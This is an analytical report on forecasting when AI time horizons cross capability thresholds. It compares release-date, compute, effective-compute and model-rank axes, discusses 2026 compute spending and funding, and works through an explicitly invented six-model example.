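When the slope halves, progress to each later threshold takes twice as long, so a threshold the old trend would have reached one year into the slowdown comes one year late, and one due after three years comes three years late. The 80% horizon reaches any given length later than the 50% horizon does, so the slowdown delays it more. Flattening lengthens the delays further. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline with compute, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

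The forecast of 2033 now looks too late. A model with a 16-hour horizon, the longest METR could measure reliably in May 2026, is only 3.4 doublings short of one month. If the best models were near that level, their horizon would have to double only once every two years for them to reach one month as late as 2033. The forecast missed the acceleration because it began from the slower 2019–2025 trend. That error does not refute the claim that a compute slowdown would reduce the trend's current slope.

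### Research compute and final training runs

In the model, research compute and training compute grow together. Denain and Wu (2026) found that final training runs made up less than half of R&D compute spending at three companies (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
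|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu took total spending from stock market filings and estimated the cost of each final run from its FLOP, an assumed rental price and an assumed utilisation. They matched spending with models released one quarter later. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on its video models and falls to about 12% without them. All three figures are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the FLOP is probably higher because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

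The two kinds of compute can therefore grow at different rates for some time. If OpenAI had raised the share for final runs from a tenth to a half, it could have made those runs five times larger without renting more chips. That is more than a year of growth at the usual rate of fourfold a year, but OpenAI would have had to cut its experiments almost in half. It probably lowered the share for final runs with GPT-5.

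At an estimated λ / β of 0.95, the model gives training compute and research compute almost equal weight. If training runs stopped growing but research compute still grew fourfold a year, the horizon's slope would fall to about 49% of its old value (0.57 / 1.17). A plot against the compute of final runs would either omit this progress or show it as a sudden improvement at fixed compute.

Serving customers also takes a growing share of compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, whereas R&D had a larger share in 2024. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. A company's total compute can thus grow fourfold while the part that improves its models grows more slowly.

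### Researchers, and AI that does research

The research equation leaves out people. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour *L* with a weight of α:

yearly growth of log *A* = (λ / β) × [(1 − α) × yearly growth of log *E* + α × yearly growth of log *L*]

They use an estimate of 0.67 for α at OpenAI, whose staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If staff growth continues and compute growth halves, they calculate that the horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Including human researchers changes the result little because their number grows more slowly than compute. A company short of money would probably also hire fewer of them.

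A more serious objection is that AI systems could do the research themselves. The model excludes what Whitfill and colleagues call a software-only singularity, in which better AI speeds up research so much that progress accelerates without more compute. To see when this would happen in the equation with labour, suppose AI supplies all the research labour, and that this labour grows with both the compute available to run the AI and the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms then speed up the search for better algorithms. If α × λ / β is below 1, this feedback fades and algorithmic progress settles at a new rate. If it is above 1, each gain speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress keeps accelerating.

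The estimates above give 0.67 × 0.95 = 0.64, so the feedback fades, but it is strong:

yearly growth of log *A* = 0.95 / (1 − 0.64) × yearly growth of log compute ≈ 2.6 × yearly growth of log compute

If compute only doubled each year, algorithms would improve about sixfold a year, close to the sevenfold improvement needed to keep the old trend going. Full automation of research could therefore hide a halving of compute growth almost completely, even without runaway progress. The faster improvement in algorithms would still depend on compute, because the AI systems doing the research need chips to run on, and progress would fade if compute stopped growing.

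| What drives algorithmic progress | Share of the old slope left when compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year |
|---|---|
| Research compute alone | 50% |
| Research compute and human researchers | About 55% |
| Causes unrelated to compute, with gains staying at 3.5-fold a year | 74% |
| Research compute and AI researchers | 93% |
| Anything that fully makes up the difference, as a plain date trend requires | 100% |

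The 93% figure is the least certain. It relies on values of α and λ / β estimated for a company where people did the research. It also assumes that more labour can substitute for scarce experiments. If labour cannot, thousands of AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.

By late 2026 developers had at least begun to move in this direction. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic told investors in a November share-sale filing that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently been doubling about every month. But spending on agents measures how much research labour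 a company is buying, not how much faster its algorithms improve, and it also adds to the demand for compute.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that this feedback, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", is the company's core business plan. An assumption that excludes AI researchers was reasonable for data up to 2025 but is much weaker for a forecast to 2030.

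### Investment and capacity in late 2026

Epoch AI's estimates show company spending still growing at close to its past pace, while the supply of chips grows more slowly.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing capacity | About 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | About 4× | 2023 to late 2026 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | About 3× | As of November 2026 |
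| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
| World stock of AI computing power | About 3× | 2025 |
| New AI computing capacity per quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7× | 2025 |

Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, Epoch AI found. It spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra. A forecaster who converted this spending to FLOP at the historical rate would have overestimated the growth in compute. Rijo reports that about $5 billion of the third-quarter total went on short-term rental, which costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts. Rental prices across the industry had also risen by about 30% by May, Epoch AI noted.

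The two leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows only by taking a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world stock triples, which gives them about 80% within five years. New capacity is now growing only 2.5-fold a year. If the world stock grew at that rate from the end of 2025, the two companies would need all of it by mid-2029, about when the trend of Kwa and colleagues reaches one month. Well before then, the companies' growth would have to slow towards the industry's rate, or the industry would have to grow faster. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth after that point would require capital spending to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

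Growth in the supply of chips could also slow. Epoch AI sees some signs that the growth of new capacity has fallen further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

Electricity and construction are limits too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the power needs and hardware cost of leading systems had doubled every year since 2019. The largest system in March 2025 needed 300 megawatts and cost $7 billion. At that rate, the largest system in March 2030 would need nearly 10 gigawatts and cost over $220 billion. Builders have kept up so far. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the chipmaker Broadcom says that land, power and buildings will determine when new capacity comes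 into use, and Nvidia's chief executive says supply meets only about 70% of demand, as reported by 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*.

Funding became a more visible constraint in the autumn. Epoch AI had projected in June that capital spending by five large technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would leave them more dependent on borrowing. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). 凤凰网's *曝OpenAI开支超预期80%！投资人已“感到厌倦* (2026) reports that OpenAI has lowered the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and has raised $11 billion so far.

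AI-related shares, which had already fallen sharply that autumn, dropped again in early December after news that OpenAI's revenue was almost 20% below its internal target. 中财网's *OpenAI营收不及预期 AI全产业链遭重挫* (2026) reports that an index of chip stocks lost 6.4% and some companies that rent out AI chips lost more than 11%, but that suppliers still have large backlogs of signed orders. Those orders make the near term more secure than the share prices suggest. A funding shortage in late 2026 would mainly reduce the capacity developers expect in 2028 and later, so it matters much more for a threshold several years away than for one due next year.

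Large commitments do not guarantee continued growth either. Anthropic has signed contracts and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, which Rijo describes as spread over the next two decades. That averages about $45 billion a year, not much more than Anthropic's third-quarter rate of roughly $40 billion a year. The payments are probably uneven, and Anthropic will sign more contracts, but the total alone is not evidence that spending will keep quadrupling.

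### OpenAI's projections have risen, but still imply a slowdown

The projections behind the 2033 forecast are out of date. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute by 2030. Hess (2026) reports in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that the projection had risen to $750 billion by July. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, but cautions that this figure may cover a broader category than the February one.

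A date trend depends on the growth these totals imply. OpenAI's president said the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If each total covers 2026 to 2030 and spending grows by a constant factor each year, that factor is 1.45 for $600 billion, 1.57 for $750 billion and 1.65 for $856 billion. With chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, compute would grow 1.9-fold to 2.1-fold a year. Even the highest projection implies only a little over half the past growth rate in log terms. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the horizon would then grow at roughly half its past pace.

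This is an average, and OpenAI could keep growing quickly for a year or two before slowing more sharply. It could also revise its plans, as it did twice between February and July. The contracts it has disclosed imply slower growth. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates that they amount to $614 billion by 2030, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). Reaching that peak from $50 billion in 2026 requires spending to grow only 1.3-fold a year. Bernstein assumes that every project goes ahead on schedule, and warns that delays and cancellations could reduce or postpone the spending.

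### Slowdowns that developers or governments choose

Compute growth might also slow by deliberate choice. According to R&D World, Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's October filing that the company would not slow down alone, and that most of its proposals depend on the rest of the industry joining in. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based on pretraining loss.

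These measures would affect the trend differently. A cap on the size of final training runs would still let research compute grow, so in the model above it removes only about half of the slope. A pause that also stopped experiments would remove nearly all of it, except for gains from users spending more on inference. A limit on loss would still let developers improve post-training. To account for such a policy, a forecaster has to specify which inputs it restricts, when it starts and whom it covers. A date trend fitted to past releases contains no information about any of these, because no comparable policy was in force during the period it covers.

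### Writing a forecast that states its assumption

A crossing date needs a condition attached. For the trend of Kwa and colleagues, it could read:

The 50% time horizon reaches one working month in mid-2029 if research and training compute at the leading companies keeps growing about fourfold a year, or if faster algorithmic progress makes up any shortfall. If compute growth falls to twofold a year at the start of 2028 and algorithmic progress slows in proportion, the date moves to the end of 2030.

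The first sentence states the growth rate that the trend assumes, and the second states the consequence of falling short of it. The forecast should also name the kind of compute, since a company's total spending includes inference and may include unusually expensive short-term rental. Readers can then compare the assumed growth rate with new figures each year and revise the date without refitting the trend.

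The growth rate that a forecast assumes has to come from the same period as its slope. A forecaster who uses the faster trend since 2023 cannot use the relationship between compute and ability from 2019–2025, because compute growth explains less of the recent slope. A cautious forecaster could split the recent slope in two, scaling the part that matches the older trend with compute and giving a separate reason to expect the rest to continue, such as further gains from reinforcement learning or from AI doing research.

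The second sentence of the example also relies on a disputed assumption about algorithms, so the forecaster should say which row of the earlier table it uses. With human researchers included, the slope falls slightly less and the date is a few months earlier. With fully automated research, the date would hardly move from mid-2029. Someone planning safeguards has reason to prepare for the earlier date, because compute growth has not yet clearly slowed and automated research could offset a slowdown when it comes.

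## One series fitted on four axes: a worked example

The six models and the threshold in this example are invented so that readers can check every step by hand. A new model appears every six months and sets a record by doubling the previous model's time horizon. The compute figures cover pre-training only.

| Model (invented) | Release (year) | Time horizon (minutes) | Log₁₀ of training compute (FLOP) |
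|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 4 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 25.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 16 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 32 | 25.9 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 64 | 25.7 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 128 | Undisclosed |

Model 5 had less pre-training and more reinforcement learning than Model 4. The capability threshold is 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. That is just above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement, so a real forecaster would also need longer tasks.

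Time horizons are easiest to compare in doublings from one minute. Model 1 is at 2 doublings (2² = 4 minutes), Model 6 is at 7, and the threshold is at 10. Changing the horizontal axis moves the points sideways but does not change these heights. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the statistical model behind METR's horizons does not use release dates, so the exponential growth over time is purely an observation.

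### Release date

The horizon doubles twice a year, so the line is:

doublings = 2 + 2 × year

It reaches 10 when the year is (10 − 2) / 2 = 4.0.

The invented points lie exactly on the line, so leaving out any one of them gives the same date. Real series have scatter, so leaving out a point can change the date. In AISI's leave-one-out test, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, around an estimate of 4.7. With the same percentage changes here, the last three doublings would take 1.3 to 1.6 years after Model 6, putting the crossing between years 3.8 and 4.1.

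### Training compute

The first four models gain three doublings over 0.9 orders of magnitude of compute, which is 3 / 0.9 = 3.33 doublings per tenfold increase. The line is:

doublings = 2 + 3.33 × (log compute − 25.0)

The threshold is eight doublings above Model 1, so the crossing level is 25.0 + 8 / 3.33 = 27.4, or about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Compute grew by 0.3 orders of magnitude every half year, or 0.6 a year, which is fourfold. Starting from Model 4, the crossing date is:

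1.5 + (27.4 − 25.9) / 0.6 = 4.0

This has to match the date trend, because compute rose in a straight line with time over these four models.

The match depends on taking the growth rate and the slope from the same series. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports, the crossing comes in year 3.6 (1.5 + 1.5 / 0.7). Using the report's 2.5-fold yearly growth for new chip capacity instead moves the crossing to about year 5.3 (1.5 + 1.5 / 0.4). Training compute is the right kind of quantity for this axis, although chip supply may limit training runs later.

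Model 5 does not fit the four-model line. At its compute, the line predicts 2 + 3.33 × 0.7 = 4.33 doublings, or 20 minutes, and the model reached 64. To include it, the forecaster fits a least-squares line to five points, whose averages are 25.5 for log compute and 4 for doublings. The slope is the sum of the products of each model's distances from the two averages, divided by the sum of its squared distances in log compute:

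(−0.5)(−2) + (−0.2)(−1) + (0.1)(0) + (0.4)(1) + (0.2)(2) = 2.0

0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.50

slope = 2.0 / 0.50 = 4.0 doublings per tenfold increase

crossing level = 25.5 + (10 − 4) / 4.0 = 27.0

Model 5 makes the line steeper because it scores well and used more compute than the average of the earlier models. If it had reached the same horizon with less compute than that average, it would have made the line flatter. The new slope has a standard error of about 1.2, so these five points cannot distinguish a slope of 4.0 from one of 3.33.

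Turning 10²⁷ FLOP into a date now requires a choice of starting point:

from Model 4: 1.5 + (27.0 − 25.9) / 0.6 = 3.3

from Model 5: 2.0 + (27.0 − 25.7) / 0.6 = 4.2

The two dates are ten months apart, even though both use the same line and growth rate. They differ because starting from Model 4 assumes that developers return to the old path of pre-training compute, while starting from Model 5 assumes that they grow from the lower base.

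OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, raised the same question. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more than either. One estimate had post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. Developers could not sustain that for much more than a year, because post-training compute would by then rival the rest of the training budget. In the invented series, a return to large pre-training runs would favour the earlier date. But a model with both large pre-training and heavy reinforcement learning might well land above the five-model line, and then even year 3.3 would be too late.

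The rule for choosing models also affects the forecast on the compute axis. There, the frontier rule from Apollo Research's backtest removes Model 4, because Model 5 did better with less compute. The remaining four disclosed models average 25.4 in log compute and 3.75 in doublings, and the slope is 1.5 / 0.30 = 5.0. The crossing level falls to 25.4 + 6.25 / 5.0 = 26.65, and counting from Model 5 puts the crossing in year 3.6. On the date axis, the same rule keeps all six models, so the forecast stays the same.

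Model 6 is still missing, as recent models usually are. Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for any of the seven models that set an ECI record after GPT-5. Its figure for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is labelled "Speculative" and is slightly higher than the 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that an older Epoch AI list gives for GPT-4.5. With real data, then, we might not even know whether compute rose or fell from Model 4 to Model 5.

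Suppose the forecaster guesses Model 6's missing compute. If compute returned to the old path, Model 6's log compute is 26.5, the six-model slope is 3.4 and the crossing level is 27.3. If compute grew from Model 5 at the usual rate, Model 6's log compute is 26.0, the slope is 4.6 and the crossing level is 26.8. The two crossing levels differ by a factor of more than three, yet both give year 3.8 when counted from Model 6, because a higher guess raises the starting point along with the crossing level. The guess therefore hardly affects the forecast date, but it matters a great deal to a company checking whether a planned run is above the crossing level.

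### Effective compute

Now let half of the yearly gain come from better algorithms. Compute contributes 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so algorithms also contribute 0.6, a fourfold efficiency gain. By the growth identity, a tenfold increase in compute with the algorithms held fixed is worth:

2 / (0.6 + 0.6) = 1.67 doublings

That is half the slope of the four-model line, which included both effects in the slope on compute. In year-0 terms, effective compute starts at 10²⁵ and grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. The crossing level is 25.0 + 8 / 1.67 = 29.8 on the log₁₀ scale, and the crossing date is again year 4.8 / 1.2 = 4.0.

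The compute axis becomes useful when compute starts growing at a different rate. Suppose log compute grows half as fast from year 2.5, so compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling. The trend value of log compute at that point is 25.0 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 26.5, which stands in for the figure Model 6's developer did not disclose. From there, three doublings of compute remain.

If algorithms keep improving fourfold a year whatever happens to compute:

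yearly gain = 1.67 × (0.3 + 0.6) = 1.5 doublings

crossing date = 2.5 + 3 / 1.5 = 4.5

If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues argue it would:

yearly gain = 1.67 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 1.0 doubling

crossing date = 2.5 + 3 / 1.0 = 5.5

When the trend crosses the threshold, log compute is 26.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 27.1 in the first case and 26.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 27.4 in the second. The four-model line also crosses the threshold at 27.4, so a forecaster who keeps using that line after compute growth slows assumes proportional slowing, perhaps without meaning to.

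The even split between compute and algorithms is also an assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the efficiency gain at about 2 to 6 times a year, and Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 times. Because the total has to stay at two doublings a year, each value implies a different gain from compute alone.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Doublings per tenfold compute, algorithms fixed | Crossing if algorithms are independent | Crossing if they slow in proportion |
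|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (none) | 3.33 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2× | 2.22 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 4× (the example) | 1.67 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 6× | 1.45 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| 50× | 0.87 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, the split between the two doesn't affect the date, because both lose half their growth. If algorithmic progress is independent of compute, varying the split from 2 to 6 moves the date by a few months, which is less than the effect of switching between these two assumptions.

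The true figure may lie between the two columns. If efficiency gains grow with the scale of training, as Gundlach and colleagues found, slower growth in compute would reduce those gains somewhat even if research continued at full speed.

Halving the growth rate is a realistic case to test. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and deploying the result. At the time, OpenAI probably had a little over $15 billion worth of compute. Simple extrapolation put a trillion-dollar cluster at around 2030, but accounting for longer lead times moved the date to around 2035. Reaching the same size in ten years instead of five halves the growth rate.

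### Model rank

In release order, Model *n* has a horizon of *n* + 1 doublings, so the threshold falls at Model 9. On the old schedule, that model appears in year (9 − 1) / 2 = 4.0.

Suppose developers release twice as often after Model 6. If each release still doubles the horizon, three more models at quarter-year intervals are enough:

2.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 3.25

If each release brings half a doubling, it takes six more, and Model 12 crosses the threshold:

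2.5 + 6 × 0.25 = 4.0

The year 3.25 date is correct only if the horizon doubles four times a year instead of twice. More frequent releases would not cause that, because halving the time between releases also halves the time developers have to add compute and improve their methods before each one.

Real releases give little support for a fixed gain from one model to the next. In Epoch AI's series of 13 record-setting reasoning models, the gain ranges from 0.3 ECI points (GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro) to 6.0 (o1-mini to o1).

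Still, the average gain in that series did not shrink much as releases became more frequent. Over the first six steps, records came 65 days apart and added 2.3 points each. Over the last six, they came 41 days apart and added 2.0. The earlier average depends heavily on the single step from o1-mini to o1. The gain per release stayed nearly constant for a while only because general ability rose faster, at 18 points a year instead of 13. A forecaster who wants to use year 3.25 therefore needs a reason to expect faster progress, such as AI speeding up research.

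*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) deals with frequent releases by measuring a company's rate of improvement over at least three months, comparing models several releases apart if necessary. In the invented series, this rate stays at two doublings a year if developers split their improvements across more releases, and rises to four if the pace of progress doubles. A few quick releases are weak evidence for either explanation. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting a doubled pace on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

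### The crossing dates compared

| Axis and case | Crossing level | Crossing date (year) | Assumption that sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | None | 4.0 | The horizon keeps doubling twice a year |
| Compute, Models 1–4 | 10^27.4 FLOP | 4.0 | Compute keeps growing fourfold a year |
| Compute, Models 1–5, from Model 4 | 10^27.0 FLOP | 3.3 | Pre-training returns to its old path |
| Compute, Models 1–5, from Model 5 | 10^27.0 FLOP | 4.2 | Pre-training grows from its lower base |
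| Effective compute, no slowdown | 10^29.8 FLOP | 4.0 | Compute and algorithms both keep their pace |
| Effective compute, slowdown | 10^29.8 FLOP | 4.5 | Algorithms do not depend on compute |
| Effective compute, slowdown | 10^29.8 FLOP | 5.5 | Algorithms slow in proportion to compute |
| Rank, old schedule | Model 9 | 4.0 | One release every half year, same gain each |
| Rank, releases twice as often | Model 9 | 3.25 | Same gain per release, so progress doubles |
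| Rank, releases twice as often | Model 12 | 4.0 | Half the gain per release |

The forecast dates run from year 3.25 to year 5.5. All four axes give year 4.0 when every input continues at its past pace, so agreement among the axes may only reflect that shared assumption. The earlier and later dates come from decisions about Model 5, the future growth of compute, the link between compute and algorithms, and the gain per release, none of which can be settled from the six measured horizons.

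### What a published forecast should state

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, states its forecasting choices briefly. It fits METR's horizons against release date, once from 2019 and once from 2023, and excludes models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. It resamples the models 10,000 times and gives bands from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the crossing dates. It says these bands reflect variation among the chosen models but not uncertainty in METR's tasks. AISI instead resamples tasks and test runs, so its bands show the uncertainty in each model's horizon.

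A forecast of a crossing date should state:

- the event that dates each model, such as the end of training, first internal use or public release
- the rule for including models, the start of the window, and the crossing date under at least one other reasonable choice
- the success rate and token budget behind the scores, and whether the threshold is within the range the test can measure
- for training compute, which stages of training the figures cover, where each figure comes from, and how the forecaster handled models without one
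- for effective compute, the yearly efficiency gain, its reference year and its source, and whether it depends on the amount of compute
- for model rank, how the models are ordered, the expected release rate, and the reason to expect the same gain per release
- for any axis other than date, the crossing level itself, the growth rate that turns it into a date, and the model or trend value from which the count starts
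- the growth in compute that the date assumes, and the date if that growth halves, with and without a matching slowdown in algorithms
- which sources of error the interval covers, and how well the same method predicted models that it had not yet seen
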